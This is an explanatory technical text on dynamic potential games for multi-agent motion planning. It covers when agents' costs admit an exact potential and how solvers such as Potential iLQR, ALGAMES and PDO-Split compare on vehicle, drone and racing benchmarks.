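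A game can also have a Hamiltonian potential but no exact potential. In a third example, a central bank sets an interest rate and a government sets a budget deficit. The bank is penalized when inflation misses its target, and the government is penalized when output misses its target. The deficit affects both inflation and output, but the interest rate affects only inflation. Dragone and colleagues give a Hamiltonian potential for this game. It has no exact potential because the deficit changes how much the bank gains by moving the rate, but the rate never changes the government's cost.

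One cannot drop the cross effect here, as one could in the advertising game. There a firm's profit was linear in its market share, so its best advertising rate did not depend on the level of that share. The bank's penalty is quadratic, so its best rate depends on how high inflation is, including the part that the deficit causes. One therefore has to keep the true equation for inflation, but the running cost that makes H^P fit it contains a costate, whereas an ordinary running cost may contain only states, controls and time. The Hamiltonian potential thus reproduces the equilibrium equations of this game without turning it into an ordinary minimisation problem. Even where a Hamiltonian potential corresponds to such a problem, the equations are only necessary conditions, so one needs a separate argument, usually from concavity, that their solution is an equilibrium. In the 2015 journal version,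 Dragone and colleagues keep the open-loop setting for their main results and make a first attempt at potentials for feedback games.

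## What the exact-potential condition requires of the agents' costs

The reduction theorem applies when each agent's cost splits into a part common to all agents and a residual that the agent cannot influence. Costs are rarely written in this form. Someone planning for ten vehicles, for example, starts with each vehicle's own objective and its penalties for being close to each of the others, and has to work out whether such a split exists. With decoupled dynamics, the answer depends only on the cost terms that couple the agents, not on terms that involve only an agent's own state and control.

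### Private and pairwise costs

Suppose agent i's running cost is

L_i = D_i(x_i, u_i) + Σ_{j≠i} C_ij(x_i, x_j).

As in the two cars' costs at the crossing, the term D_i is private and C_ij is what agent i pays for being near agent j. Let the terminal cost S_i depend only on agent i's own final state. Kavuncu and colleagues prove that the game has a potential if, for every pair of agents,

C_ij(x_i, x_j) = C_ji(x_j, x_i).

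The common running cost is then the sum of all the private terms plus each pair's term counted once,

p = Σ_i D_i + Σ_{i<j} C_ij,

and the common terminal cost is the sum of the S_i.

Three agents are enough to see why. Here

p = D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + C_12 + C_13 + C_23.

Agent 1 pays L_1 = D_1 + C_12 + C_13, so its residual is L_1 − p = −D_2 − D_3 − C_23, which contains nothing of agent 1's. Agent 2 pays L_2 = D_2 + C_21 + C_23, and

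L_2 − p = −D_1 − D_3 − C_13 + (C_21 − C_12).

The bracket contains agent 2's own state, which agent 2's residual must not contain. Symmetry makes the bracket zero. For agent 3, the brackets are C_31 − C_13 and C_32 − C_23, and symmetry makes them zero too. With N agents, agent i's residual is minus the sum of all terms in p that do not involve agent i.

p includes each pair's term once, as in the example of the two agents on a line, whereas the sum of all the agents' costs includes it twice. A team that minimised this sum would give every collision term twice the weight that a self-interested agent gives it.

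The theorem allows agents to have different destinations, preferred speeds, effort weights and dynamics, so a quadcopter and a wheeled robot can play the same game. The strength of the coupling can also vary from pair to pair, but it must be the same for both agents in a pair. Two drones with fragile loads might keep five metres apart while each passes within one metre of a third. If drone 1's penalty starts at five metres from drone 2, then drone 2's penalty must start at five metres from drone 1, and the two must grow at the same rate. In their simulations, Kavuncu and colleagues used the same function for every pair, (d − 2.4)² when the distance d is below 2.4 metres and zero otherwise.

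### A test in states and controls together

Not all costs consist of neat pairwise terms, and Guo and Zhang give a test for the general case. It assumes decoupled dynamics and strategies that react at most to the agent's own state, which includes open-loop plans. Suppose that the costs are twice continuously differentiable and obey mild growth limits. The game has an exact potential if, for every pair i and j and at all times, states and controls,

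∂²L_i/∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²L_j/∂x_i∂x_j,

∂²L_i/∂u_i∂u_j = ∂²L_j/∂u_i∂u_j,

∂²L_i/∂x_i∂u_j = ∂²L_j/∂x_i∂u_j,

∂²L_i/∂u_i∂x_j = ∂²L_j/∂u_i∂x_j,

and the terminal costs satisfy the equation for the states. When states and controls are vectors, each line is an equation between matrices.

This is the derivative test for one-shot games with a larger set of choices. It treats each agent as if, at a given moment, it could choose its state as freely as its control, so that its choice is the pair (x_i, u_i). If the cross-derivatives agree, integration gives a single function F as before, and L_i − F is a residual in the sense of the reduction theorem. Guo, Li and Zhang (2024) conclude in *An α-Potential Game Framework for N-Player Dynamic Games* that, when the dynamics are decoupled, a dynamic game with any number of players has an exact potential if its costs have a potential as a one-shot game.

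For pairwise costs, the test shows that requiring C_ij = C_ji is slightly stronger than necessary. Suppose agent 2 adds (x_1 − x_2)² to agent 1's cost, and agent 1 adds −2x_1x_2 to agent 2's. Both functions have the cross-derivative −2, and they differ by x_1² + x_2². Each of those squares depends on only one agent, so p can include x_1² from agent 1's cost and leave x_2² in agent 1's residual. However, the test requires more smoothness than the theorem. The 2.4-metre penalty has no second derivative at the distance where it switches on, so the test does not strictly apply to it, although the split into common part and residual needs no derivatives.

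Guo and Zhang also apply the test to agents whose costs depend on the average state of the others. Suppose states are scalar and agent i has cost Q_i x_i² + Q̄(x_i − γm_i)², where m_i is the mean state of the other N − 1 agents. The cross-derivative for any pair is −2γQ̄/(N − 1), whichever of the two agents' costs is differentiated. The private weights Q_i may differ, but all agents must share the same Q̄ and γ. The condition would fail, for example, if one trader followed the market average closely and another barely followed it.

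It is tempting to check only the controls, since those are what the agents choose. Guo and Zhang warn that this is not enough, and a small game shows why. Let two agents start at 0 with ẋ_i = u_i and pay

L_i = u_i² + q_i (x_1 − x_2)².

Neither cost contains a product of u_1 and u_2, so the cross-derivatives in the controls are zero for both agents. The cross-derivatives in the states are −2q_1 for agent 1's cost and −2q_2 for agent 2's.

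The four-step cycle confirms that unequal q_i rule out an exact potential. Give each agent two plans for one unit of time, standing still or walking at speed 1. Walking costs 1 in effort. If only one of them walks, the gap at time t is t, and its square integrates to 1/3. Starting with both standing still:

- agent 1 sets off, and its cost changes by 1 + q_1/3;
- agent 2 sets off as well, closing the gap, and its cost changes by 1 − q_2/3;
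- agent 1 switches back to standing still, and its cost changes by −1 + q_1/3;
- agent 2 does the same, and its cost changes by −1 − q_2/3.

The changes sum to 2(q_1 − q_2)/3, which is zero only if q_1 = q_2. Unlike in the platform game, neither agent can move the other here, but each agent's control affects its own later position, and the other agent's cost depends on that position.

All of this depends on decoupled dynamics. At the opposite extreme, each agent can push the whole shared state in any direction. Guo and Zhang prove that a linear-quadratic game of this kind, with strategies linear in the whole state, has an exact potential from every starting state if and only if all the agents have identical costs, including the costs they assign to one another's controls. For example, two people pushing the same trolley would have to want it in the same place, and each would have to give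 the other's effort the same weight the other gives it.

### A crowd in motion

Guo and Zhang's main example is a crowd in which person i has a private cost and also pays h_ij(x_i − x_j) for each other person j. The condition is

h_ij(z) = h_ji(−z) for every pair and every displacement z.

If Anna stands one metre east of Ben, the cost to her of his presence must equal the cost to him of hers. Both costs may be higher than when Ben is the one to the east, as long as they are equal in each arrangement. If every pair meets this condition, people can have their own destinations and walking speeds, and they can react to each neighbour differently. Guo and Zhang rightly present this as a gain over earlier crowd models, which required everyone to be alike.

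A game can fail the condition even when all agents have the same cost function. Suppose everyone in a crowd walks east, and each person incurs a cost of 3 when someone is one metre ahead and a cost of 1 when someone is one metre behind. If two people walk in single file one metre apart, the one behind incurs a cost of 3 and the one in front a cost of 1. The game fails the condition because the cost function treats the two directions differently.

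*Distributed games with jumps* (2025) models a crowd in which person i's cost from person j is q_ij K(x_i − x_j), where the function K is the same for everyone and the weight q_ij depends on the ordered pair. People avoid crowded places if K decreases with distance and gather if it increases. The weights are symmetric when everyone reacts equally to everyone else. The paper also covers asymmetric weights that come from an undirected graph of connections, since two connected people can still give each other different weights. For example, if each person reacts to the average of their neighbours, someone with a single neighbour gives that neighbour a weight of 1, but a neighbour with five connections gives them a weight of only 1/5.

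### Which interactions pass

Collision avoidance with equal weights is the standard case that satisfies the condition. Two cars at a crossing can have different speeds, routes and brakes, and their game has an exact potential as long as both costs include the same penalty for the same distance between them.

Suppose one driver is cautious and the other aggressive. Driver i's proximity cost is λ_ij K(x_i − x_j), where K(z) = K(−z), and the weight λ_ij is 4 for the cautious driver and 1 for the aggressive one. The cross-derivatives, −4K″ and −K″, are unequal, so the game has no exact potential. Using a single weight for both drivers, such as 2, assumes that they fear a near miss equally. The computed plans would then tend to make the aggressive driver yield too readily and the cautious one not readily enough.

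Whether the game satisfies the exact condition depends on how one describes aggression, though. If both drivers have a weight of 4 on the collision term, and the aggressive driver is described as impatient, with private terms four times as large as before, the game satisfies the condition because it doesn't restrict private terms. Yet the aggressive driver has the same preferences in both descriptions, since the new cost is the original multiplied by 4. The exact condition therefore depends partly on the units of the costs, so rescaling can sometimes make a failing game satisfy it. Rescaling does not help if the penalties have different shapes. If the cautious driver reacts to anything closer than five metres and the aggressive one only to things closer than two, then at three metres the first penalty is still changing while the second is flat at zero, so no constant factor turns one into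 the other.

Symmetry is even less plausible between a pedestrian and a lorry. In *α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Di, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate traffic with large, medium and small vehicles whose interaction strengths depend on size. One of their forms for the weight is λ_ij = γ_i τ_j, where γ_i is agent i's sensitivity to others and τ_j is agent j's influence on others. These weights are symmetric only if γ_i/τ_i is the same for everyone, so an agent ten times as sensitive as another must also be ten times as influential. On the road, the more sensitive agent is usually the less influential one. If the pedestrian has sensitivity 10 and influence 1, and the lorry has sensitivity 1 and influence 10, the pedestrian's weight is 100 and the lorry's is 1. Assuming symmetry means assuming that the lorry driver cares as much about avoiding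 the collision as the pedestrian does. That might hold for a driver who fully takes the pedestrian's injury into account, out of conscience or fear of the law, but the geometry of the encounter doesn't guarantee it.

The exact-potential condition fails when one agent's cost couples the two agents' states and the other's does not. Suppose a car at x_2 wants to stay a distance g behind its leader at x_1, so its cost is (x_1 − x_2 − g)², while the leader's cost ignores the follower. The cross-derivatives of the two costs are −2 and 0, but an exact potential requires them to be equal. Putting the spacing term in a shared cost would make the leader slow down whenever the follower fell behind, which the leader's own cost gives it no reason to do. Multiplying each agent's cost by a positive constant doesn't help, because one cross-derivative stays zero and the other does not. The game is still easy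 to solve without a potential. The leader's problem does not involve the follower, so one can solve it first and then solve the follower's problem with the leader's path given.

The penalty may also depend on the agent's own speed, because a fast collision is worse than a slow one. Suppose car i's penalty is v_i² K(y_1, y_2). The cross-derivative of car 1's cost with respect to its own speed and car 2's position is 2v_1 ∂K/∂y_2. Car 2's cost does not contain v_1, so the corresponding derivative is zero and the condition fails. It also fails for the two positions whenever the speeds differ. Speed is part of the state if the cars choose accelerations and a control if they choose velocities directly. In both models, checking only the derivatives with respect to the controls would miss the problem.

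The game still meets the exact-potential condition if both cars' costs include the same speed-dependent term, (v_1² + v_2²) K. For cars that meet at right angles, v_1² + v_2² is the square of their relative speed, so the term makes some physical sense. It assumes that each driver minds the other car's speed as much as their own. A driver who creeps into the crossing would have a high cost for being near a speeding car, but almost none under the own-speed version.

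In racing, only some of the cost terms satisfy the exact-potential condition. The collision term can be symmetric, since a crash is bad for both cars. A term that rewards each car for the size of its lead is also compatible with an exact potential. Car 1 then minimises x_2(T) − x_1(T) and car 2 minimises x_1(T) − x_2(T). These goals are directly opposed, but the two variables are never multiplied together, so both cross-derivatives are zero and each car simply drives as fast as it can.

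A prize for winning changes this. Let W(z) be the value of finishing with a lead of z, and let the prize be fixed, so one car gains what the other loses. The cross-derivatives of the two cars' costs are then W″(z) and −W″(z), which are equal only where W is a straight line. W is curved near a close finish, so the costs don't meet the exact-potential condition there.

Blocking in a car race most clearly violates the condition. The car in front wants to match the sideways position of the car behind, so its cost includes (w_1 − w_2)², where w_i is car i's position across the track. The car behind wants a free lane, so its cost includes −(w_1 − w_2)². These interests are opposed, as in matching pennies, which rules out an exact or weighted potential. If both cars had the same term, either the car behind would want to be blocked or the car in front would want to let it past.

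*A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) studies a payoff of this kind, which rewards a car for preventing an overtake even when that does not maximise its own progress. The game's Nash equilibria produce blocking only in particular cases, but if one car commits to its trajectory first and the other responds, blocking appears whenever it is possible. For races with overtaking and blocking, *α-RACER* (Kalaria, 2024) uses simulated races to learn a function that approximately tracks each car's gains, instead of looking for an exact potential. It then maximises that function during the race. In three-car races it did better than several existing methods.

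Agents' costs can satisfy the exact-potential condition even when one agent harms others and bears none of the harm itself. Suppose a lorry's exhaust adds e(u_1) to the cost of each resident of a street, where u_1 is the lorry's engine power, and adds nothing to the lorry's own cost. This added cost does not depend on where the residents are or what they do, so its cross-derivatives are zero and all of it goes into their residuals. The potential therefore leaves out this harm, however large, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

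The result changes if residents can move to reduce the noise they hear. If engine noise fades with distance, it costs a resident e(u_1, x_1 − x_2). The resident's best position then depends on the lorry's power and position, while the lorry's best choices do not depend on the resident. The cross-derivatives are therefore nonzero for the resident's cost and zero for the lorry's, so the exact-potential condition fails. Adding the noise cost as a common term would make the lorry driver avoid residents as if the driver also bore that cost.

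### How restrictive symmetry is

Many ordinary encounters fail the exact condition, so it may not describe much of the world. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, call pairwise symmetry restrictive for mixed traffic, where vehicles have different objectives and react to one another unequally. They point out that the requirement applies even to plans fixed in advance, which are the easiest case. Their own model keeps a single symmetric proximity function K but lets the weights λ_ij and λ_ji differ, so in general it gives only an approximate equilibrium. One of their simulations is an intersection where some cars have priority. Right-of-way rules plausibly create asymmetry by design, since they give the car that must yield an extra reason to keep its distance. More broadly, Guo and colleagues point out that most dynamic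 games with strategies that react to the state have no exact potential.

The usual reply is that collision costs depend on distance, which is the same for both agents. Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) make this argument for drones and air taxis in *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*. Each aircraft has a collision cost of −μ(d²), where d is the distance to another aircraft and μ is an increasing function, such as a logarithm. Since every aircraft has the same μ, the symmetry condition holds. They consider the assumption natural for collision avoidance, where the cost should grow as two aircraft approach each other.

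Distance is symmetric, but a cost that depends only on distance is a function α_ij(d) that may differ between agents. The cautious and aggressive drivers both react to distance alone, yet their game fails the exact-potential condition because they don't share a common μ. Some agents also react to more than distance, since a driver usually pays more attention to the car in front than to the one behind.

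Whether the common function is reasonable depends on where the costs come from. A company that programs a fleet of drones chooses their collision penalties and can easily make them equal. With human drivers, a planner has to estimate the penalties, and assuming that they are equal may be wrong. A planner for a robot among people can choose the robot's penalty in each robot-person pair but has to guess the person's.

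*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) models unknown intentions by giving each agent several possible types and treating every type as a separate player. It explicitly assumes symmetric pairwise costs for every pair of types belonging to different agents. This is easy to satisfy when the types are destinations, such as turning left or going straight on, because a destination affects only the agent's own cost terms. If the types are temperaments, however, a car that might be either timid or reckless would need the same pairwise term as its neighbour in both cases, so the neighbour's term would have to change with the car's type.

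Extra caution can reintroduce the asymmetry even when all agents use the same distance penalty. Qin and colleagues have each aircraft plan for others straying from their plans. At each time step, it assumes that an adversary may alter another aircraft's controls, up to a fixed budget, to bring the two as close as possible. The planning aircraft's penalty then depends on the distance to the nearest point the other could reach. The new game still has an exact potential, and simulations with up to eight aircraft gave safer trajectories in risky configurations with only a modest increase in computing time.

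The proof assumes the same budget for all aircraft. If aircraft 1 allows for large errors by aircraft 2, but aircraft 2 allows for only small errors by aircraft 1, they assign different costs to the same separation. Qin and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that an ordinal potential might still exist under some conditions. They also assume identical linear dynamics, which the pairwise theorem does not require. An agile drone could stray further than a heavy aircraft on the same budget, so the heavy aircraft would treat the two as closer together than the drone would.

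## How the single problem is solved, and how much time it saves

When the agents' costs meet the exact-potential condition, the game reduces to one optimal control problem. Its state is large because it contains the positions and speeds of all the agents, but in principle any method that plans the motion of a single robot can solve it. Kavuncu and colleagues used the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), a standard method in robotics, and called the combination Potential iLQR. A control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost has an exact solution, which a computer can find in one sweep backwards through time. iLQR approximates the real problem with one of this kind, solves it, and uses the solution to construct a better approximation.

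### Potential iLQR step by step

The algorithm divides time into short steps. At step k, x̄_k and ū_k are the joint state and joint control of the current plan, and δx_k and δu_k are small departures from them.

1. Guess the controls. Potential iLQR sets them all to zero, so a vehicle that steers and accelerates simply keeps its initial heading and speed.
2. Simulate the dynamics with these controls to get a path for every agent.
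3. Linearise the dynamics around that path. Departures then follow δx_{k+1} = A_k δx_k + B_k δu_k, where the matrices A_k and B_k contain the derivatives of the dynamics. For example, a vehicle with heading θ and speed v moves east at the rate v cos θ, and small changes in speed and heading alter this rate by cos θ̄ δv − v̄ sin θ̄ δθ.
4. Replace the potential by a quadratic function that has the same value, slopes and curvatures along the path.
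5. Find the best change of controls for this simplified problem by working backwards from the final time.
6. Simulate the new controls, and return to step 3 until the plan stops changing.

Step 5 uses the Riccati recursion. Let Q_k and R_k be the curvature matrices of the running cost in the states and in the controls, and q_k and r_k its slopes. (The costs here contain no products of a state and a control.) The least cost that remains from step k onwards is then a quadratic function of the departure, ½ δx_kᵀ M_k δx_k + m_kᵀ δx_k plus a constant. At the final time, M and m are the curvature and slope of the terminal cost. For every earlier step,

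G_k = R_k + B_kᵀ M_{k+1} B_k,

K_k = G_k⁻¹ B_kᵀ M_{k+1} A_k,

M_k = Q_k + A_kᵀ M_{k+1} A_k − A_kᵀ M_{k+1} B_k K_k,

m_k = q_k + A_kᵀ m_{k+1} − K_kᵀ (r_k + B_kᵀ m_{k+1}),

and the best change of control is

δu_k = −K_k δx_k − G_k⁻¹ (r_k + B_kᵀ m_{k+1}).

The last term changes the plan, and K_k corrects for the deviations that earlier changes cause. The vector m_k is the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to the state, like the costate in the maximum principle.

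If the real problem is already linear-quadratic, as with the two agents on a line, a single sweep gives the answer from any initial guess. Turning vehicles and collision penalties require repeated sweeps, and the penalties also cause a difficulty in step 4. The earlier collision penalty, for example, is (d − 2.4)² at distances d below 2.4 metres. Its second derivative is 2 along the line that joins the vehicles, but at right angles to that line it is 2(d − 2.4)/d, which is negative (−2 at 1.2 metres). The quadratic approximation can therefore curve downwards in some directions, and then the simplified problem may have no minimum. To deal with this, implementations of iLQR usually add a positive amount to the diagonal of G_k. The negative curvature arises because two vehicles that meet head-on can lower the penalty by swerving to either side, and the algorithm may settle in a local minimum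 on one side or the other.

Implementations also commonly shorten any step that raises the cost. A game with N costs has no such simple test of progress.

A planner usually executes only the first part of its plan, then measures the state and solves the problem again from there, with the final time moved forward by the duration of the part it executed. In the intersection simulation of Kavuncu and colleagues, the planner looks one second ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. Replanning lets the agents respond to disturbances, although it only approximates a feedback strategy. It also limits the solver's time, because each new plan must be ready before the old one is out of date.

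### What iLQGames does differently

iLQGames, a solver for general differential games, also linearises the dynamics around a trial path and repeats until convergence. It then approximates N costs instead of one potential, and at each iteration it has to solve a linear-quadratic game. Every agent has its own matrix M_i for its remaining cost. If B_i is the part of B that belongs to agent i's control, the gains K_i have to satisfy

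(R_i + B_iᵀ M_i B_i) K_i + B_iᵀ M_i Σ_{j≠i} B_j K_j = B_iᵀ M_i A

for all agents at once, at every time step. (The time subscripts are omitted, and M_i refers to the following step.) Each agent's equation contains the gains of all the others, so this is the coupling between the agents' control problems in matrix form.

The gains that iLQGames computes describe feedback strategies, whereas Potential iLQR computes an open-loop equilibrium. Some of the extra time iLQGames takes therefore goes into computing strategies that react to the current state.

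Kavuncu and colleagues give the complexity of their method as O(n³) and that of iLQGames as O(N³n³), where N is the number of agents and n is the dimension of the joint state. This means that the work grows at most in proportion to n³ and N³n³ respectively. The number of agents affects both bounds, because n grows with N. With four state components per vehicle, n = 4N, so doubling the number of vehicles multiplies n³ by 8 and N³n³ by 64. Going from ten vehicles to a hundred raises n³ from 64,000 to 64 million.

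The factor N³ is also probably too large. By a direct count, one backward step of iLQGames takes about n³ operations for each of the N matrices M_i, and roughly another n³ for the coupled equations if there are no more controls than states, so the total is proportional to N n³. For three vehicles, iLQGames would do about 3 times the work per iteration by this count, and 27 times by the published formula. Neither figure includes the number of iterations, which can differ between the solvers.

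### The experiments of 2021

Kavuncu and colleagues measured the difference by simulating three vehicles at an intersection, each with its own destination. They ran both solvers from 1,000 random starting conditions, planning five seconds ahead. Potential iLQR took 14 milliseconds on average and iLQGames took 89, with standard deviations of 8 and 50 milliseconds. The ratio of the averages is a little over 6, between the two theoretical estimates. For a planner that has to finish within a time step of 0.1 seconds, the spread matters as much as the average. Potential iLQR's average is well below that limit, whereas iLQGames probably exceeded it on many of the starts.

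They also flew two palm-sized quadcopters, using a motion-capture system to track their positions. In one scenario the quadcopters swapped positions about 1.8 metres apart at the same height. In the other, each also had to finish a metre higher than it started. The planner looked one second ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds and sent new waypoints 20 times a second. Both quadcopters kept to their nominal paths until they came within the penalty distance, then changed altitude to pass.

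These results cover a narrow range of cases. Every pair had the same symmetric penalty, and there were never more than three agents, so the experiments give little evidence of how the advantage grows with N. One program planned for both quadcopters, so neither had to deal with an agent that made its own plans. The collision penalty was also soft. The expression (d − 2.4)² never exceeds 5.76, even when two vehicles occupy the same point, so a vehicle whose objective gives enough weight to reaching its destination would drive through another.

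### Hard constraints

Constraints at each step, written g(x, u) ≤ 0, can forbid collisions, for example by requiring a minimum distance between agents. Zazo and colleagues extended dynamic potential games to problems with such constraints and applied them to communications problems, such as relay nodes with limited batteries and links with limited capacity. Their proof shows that each player's necessary conditions in the game match those of the single control problem if the potential has the same slopes as each player's cost in that player's own states and controls, and if every player has the same multipliers.

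*Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2022) applied this to vehicles that interact only through shared constraints, where each vehicle's cost depends only on its own states and controls. The potential is then the sum of all the costs. Because the costs contain no penalties between vehicles, symmetric penalties are no longer necessary, and the costs may differ in any way from one vehicle to another.

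They state the theorem for general dynamics, but it requires decoupled ones. In the earlier game, agent 1 pushes the platform on which agent 2 walks. If neither agent cares about the gap between them, agent 1's best velocity is 1/2, but minimising the sum of the two costs gives 1/5, because agent 1's motion also raises agent 2's cost. The vehicles in the experiments have decoupled dynamics, so this problem does not affect them.

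The symmetry requirement also moves to the constraints, so both agents must accept the same limit. If one driver insists on a five-metre gap and the other would accept two, the single planner enforces five metres on both. The second driver may then gain by moving closer, in which case the plan is not an equilibrium.

When a shared constraint binds, the game usually has many equilibria. Suppose two vehicles on one road both aim to stop at position 0 but must end at least one metre apart, with vehicle 1 in front. Vehicle i has cost z_i², where z_i is its final position, and the constraint is z_1 − z_2 ≥ 1. Any z_1 between 0 and 1, together with z_2 = z_1 − 1, is an equilibrium, because neither vehicle can move closer to 0 without violating the constraint. The planner minimises z_1² + z_2² and picks z_1 = 1/2 and z_2 = −1/2. There both vehicles have the same multiplier, because loosening the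 constraint slightly would lower their costs at the same rate. At z_1 = 0.9 the rates would be 1.8 for vehicle 1 and 0.2 for vehicle 2.

The planner's choice depends on the units of the costs. Multiplying vehicle 2's cost by 4 changes neither its preferences nor the set of equilibria, but the planner now minimises z_1² + 4z_2² and picks 4/5 and −1/5, so vehicle 1 gives way more. Zazo and colleagues note that solutions with shared multipliers form only a subclass of the equilibria, and that earlier work on static games described the others as unstable. In this example the others do not look unstable in any strong sense. If vehicle 1 drifts back from 0.9 to 0.8, vehicle 2 backs off to −0.2, and the pair stays there.

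Most solvers for general games make the same selection. In *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) give all players one multiplier for each shared constraint. They call this the standard convention, because otherwise the multipliers are not unique. The restriction to shared multipliers is therefore not a weakness specific to the potential method.

Bhatt and colleagues solved the constrained problem with ALTRO, an existing solver for single-agent trajectories. For each violated constraint, ALTRO adds to the potential a multiplier times the violation and a penalty on the violation squared. It minimises the total with iLQR, updates the multipliers and penalties, and repeats until the largest violation is within tolerance. A final correction moves the solution onto the constraints that bind.

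In the test, four vehicles started at the corners of a square with 3-metre sides, and each had to reach the opposite corner while staying at least 0.3 metres from the others. Over 200 random starts, the potential method took 26 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 34. ALGAMES, a general solver for games with constraints, averaged 577 milliseconds, about 22 times as long, with a standard deviation of 28. The potential method needed only about 20 milliseconds for most starts, so its large standard deviation suggests that a few were much slower. ALGAMES never finished in under 500 milliseconds, and its narrow spread may reflect a fixed overhead in the program as much as the difficulty of the game.

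In a second experiment, two quadcopters carried a rod half a metre long through a room where two people were walking. The rod fixed the distance between the quadcopters at every moment, which a soft penalty could only approximate. The quadcopters turned the rod in flight to avoid the people. The model treats the people as players who also plan around the quadcopters, under the same collision constraint. A person looking at a phone does not do this, so the plan would wrongly rely on that person giving way.

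### Dividing the work among the agents

The plans described so far cover all the agents together. In *Distributed Potential iLQR*, Williams, Chen and Mehr (2023) instead let each agent solve a smaller problem. They connect two agents in a graph whenever their predicted paths bring them within a chosen multiple of the collision distance. Each agent minimises a local potential that contains its own private costs, those of its neighbours in the graph, and the collision terms between itself and each neighbour, but not the collision terms between two neighbours. The agent carries out its own part of the solution, discards the rest, and communicates its controls so that the others can update the graph before the next plan.

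In their five-agent example, the connected pairs are agents 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 4 and 5. With four state components per agent, the full problem has 20 components, and 20³ is 8,000. Agent 2 has the largest local problem, with 16 components and a cube of 4,096, and agent 5 has the smallest, with 8 components and a cube of 512. The five cubes add up to 9,792, so the total work does not fall, but if the agents compute in parallel, the slowest finishes in about half the time the full problem takes. The saving is much larger when many agents have few neighbours each, and it disappears when all the agents are close to one another.

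The local solutions may be inconsistent with each other. Agent 5 predicts agent 4's path without considering agent 2, so the prediction is wrong if agent 4 swerves to avoid agent 2. Frequent replanning can correct such errors, but the combined plan is no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium. Williams and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees and the size of the loss to future work.

In simulations with 30 random starts and 40-step plans, the distributed version solved faster than the centralised one for all three types of vehicle, and the gap grew with the number of agents. When a time limit forced each solver to stop early, the distance the agents still had to travel to their goals became erratic with the centralised planner above six agents. With the distributed planner, that distance was more consistent and usually shorter. The method also steered five real quadcopters, although a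 single laptop did all the computing. The quadcopters met in two separate groups, which suits a method that divides the problem by proximity. The trajectories were sensitive to the choice of cost weights.

### How far general solvers have caught up

The factor of 22 over ALGAMES compares solvers from 2022, and the gap remained wide for a few years afterwards. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* compares several solvers on its game of uncertain intentions, where the number of players rises quickly. iLQGames, the only one that tried to solve the original game directly, took far longer than the others, and its plans were poor when it did finish in a reasonable time. The others all minimised the potential, and the fastest split that work among parallel processes. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025)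 finds three established general solvers inadequate for real-time use. PATH, the usual choice for equilibrium conditions of this type, cannot produce solutions at a high rate, ALGAMES scales badly with the number of players, and DG-SQP is more robust but still slow.

Newer general solvers have since closed much of this gap, and the structure of the equations helps explain why they could. ALGAMES and its successors use Newton's method. They gather the first-order conditions of all agents into one system R(z) = 0, where z contains the states, controls and multipliers, and repeatedly solve

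J Δz = −R(z)

for the correction Δz, where J is the matrix of derivatives of R. With decoupled dynamics and shared multipliers on the constraints, this system has no more unknowns than the single control problem, as with the ten cars earlier. The factor by which iLQGames falls behind as N grows therefore does not carry over to these solvers.

A potential still helps a Newton solver because it makes J symmetric, which roughly halves the arithmetic needed to factorise J. It also gives the solver a cost to lower. Without such a cost, Newton's method can converge to a point where the first-order conditions hold but some agent is at a maximum or saddle point of its own cost.

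Zhang and Tsiotras address this second problem with a solver that splits the part of J that comes from the costs into a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix. It factorises the symmetric part as LDLᵀ, with D diagonal, and replaces the negative entries of D with their absolute values, so that the steps tend to move away from saddle points. It also checks for each agent separately whether the result is at least a local minimum. In a motorway merging game with two to eight cars, the correction clearly raised the share of solutions that passed this check, but slightly fewer runs converged. Both the pass rate and the convergence rate fell as the number of cars grew. The solver was more than four times as fast as earlier Newton methods. It planned for a race of six miniature cars in 120 milliseconds on average, running two copies from different initial guesses in case one failed. *Inertia-Corrected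 Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a similar race with four cars, in which a plan of 20 steps typically took less than 130 milliseconds.

Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, use the potential in another way, as a tool for solving games that do not have one. They write J = S + A, where S is symmetric and A antisymmetric. In a game with an exact potential, A is zero. In other games, A contains the differences between the cross-derivatives that an exact potential would require to be equal. The solver factorises only S and moves A to the right-hand side, where it uses the previous estimate:

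S Δz_new = −R(z) − A Δz_old.

The two agents on a line show how this works. Give them weights of q_1 = 1 and q_2 = 3 on the gap between them, which rules out an exact potential. The equilibrium conditions are 3z_1 − z_2 = 1 and 5z_2 − 3z_1 = −1, with the solution z_1 = 1/3 and z_2 = 0. The coefficients of the other agent's position are −1 and −3. The symmetric part has −2 in both places, so one repeatedly solves

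3z_1 − 2z_2 = 1 − (old z_2),

5z_2 − 2z_1 = −1 + (old z_1).

Starting from zero, the estimates are (0.273, −0.091), (0.364, 0), (0.339, 0.008) and (0.331, 0). Each pass multiplies the error by about 0.3 on average. In general, the process converges to the exact Newton step if every eigenvalue of S⁻¹A has absolute value below 1. In the earlier game of pure conflict, where the agents' best replies cycle, the largest absolute value is exactly 1 and the estimates cycle too. Each pass takes little computation because it reuses the factorisation of S.

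This value averaged 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ on Zhang and colleagues' motorway merging game and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ on their racing game, so the antisymmetric part was almost absent. The solver ran substantially faster than the existing general solvers, especially with many cars. In a physical race of eight miniature cars, it always found a 20-step joint plan in less than 200 milliseconds. The cars blocked and overtook one another, although each car's cost depends only on its own progress, speed and position on the track. They interact through shared collision constraints.

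The game that Bhatt and colleagues reduced to a single problem has this structure. The merging game of Zhang and Tsiotras appears to have it too, because outside the constraints the cars are coupled only by a reward for being ahead, which is linear in their positions. These benchmarks therefore measure speed well but are a weak test of games with strongly asymmetric costs. Direct minimisation of the potential could usefully be timed on them as well, but both papers compare their solvers only with other general solvers.

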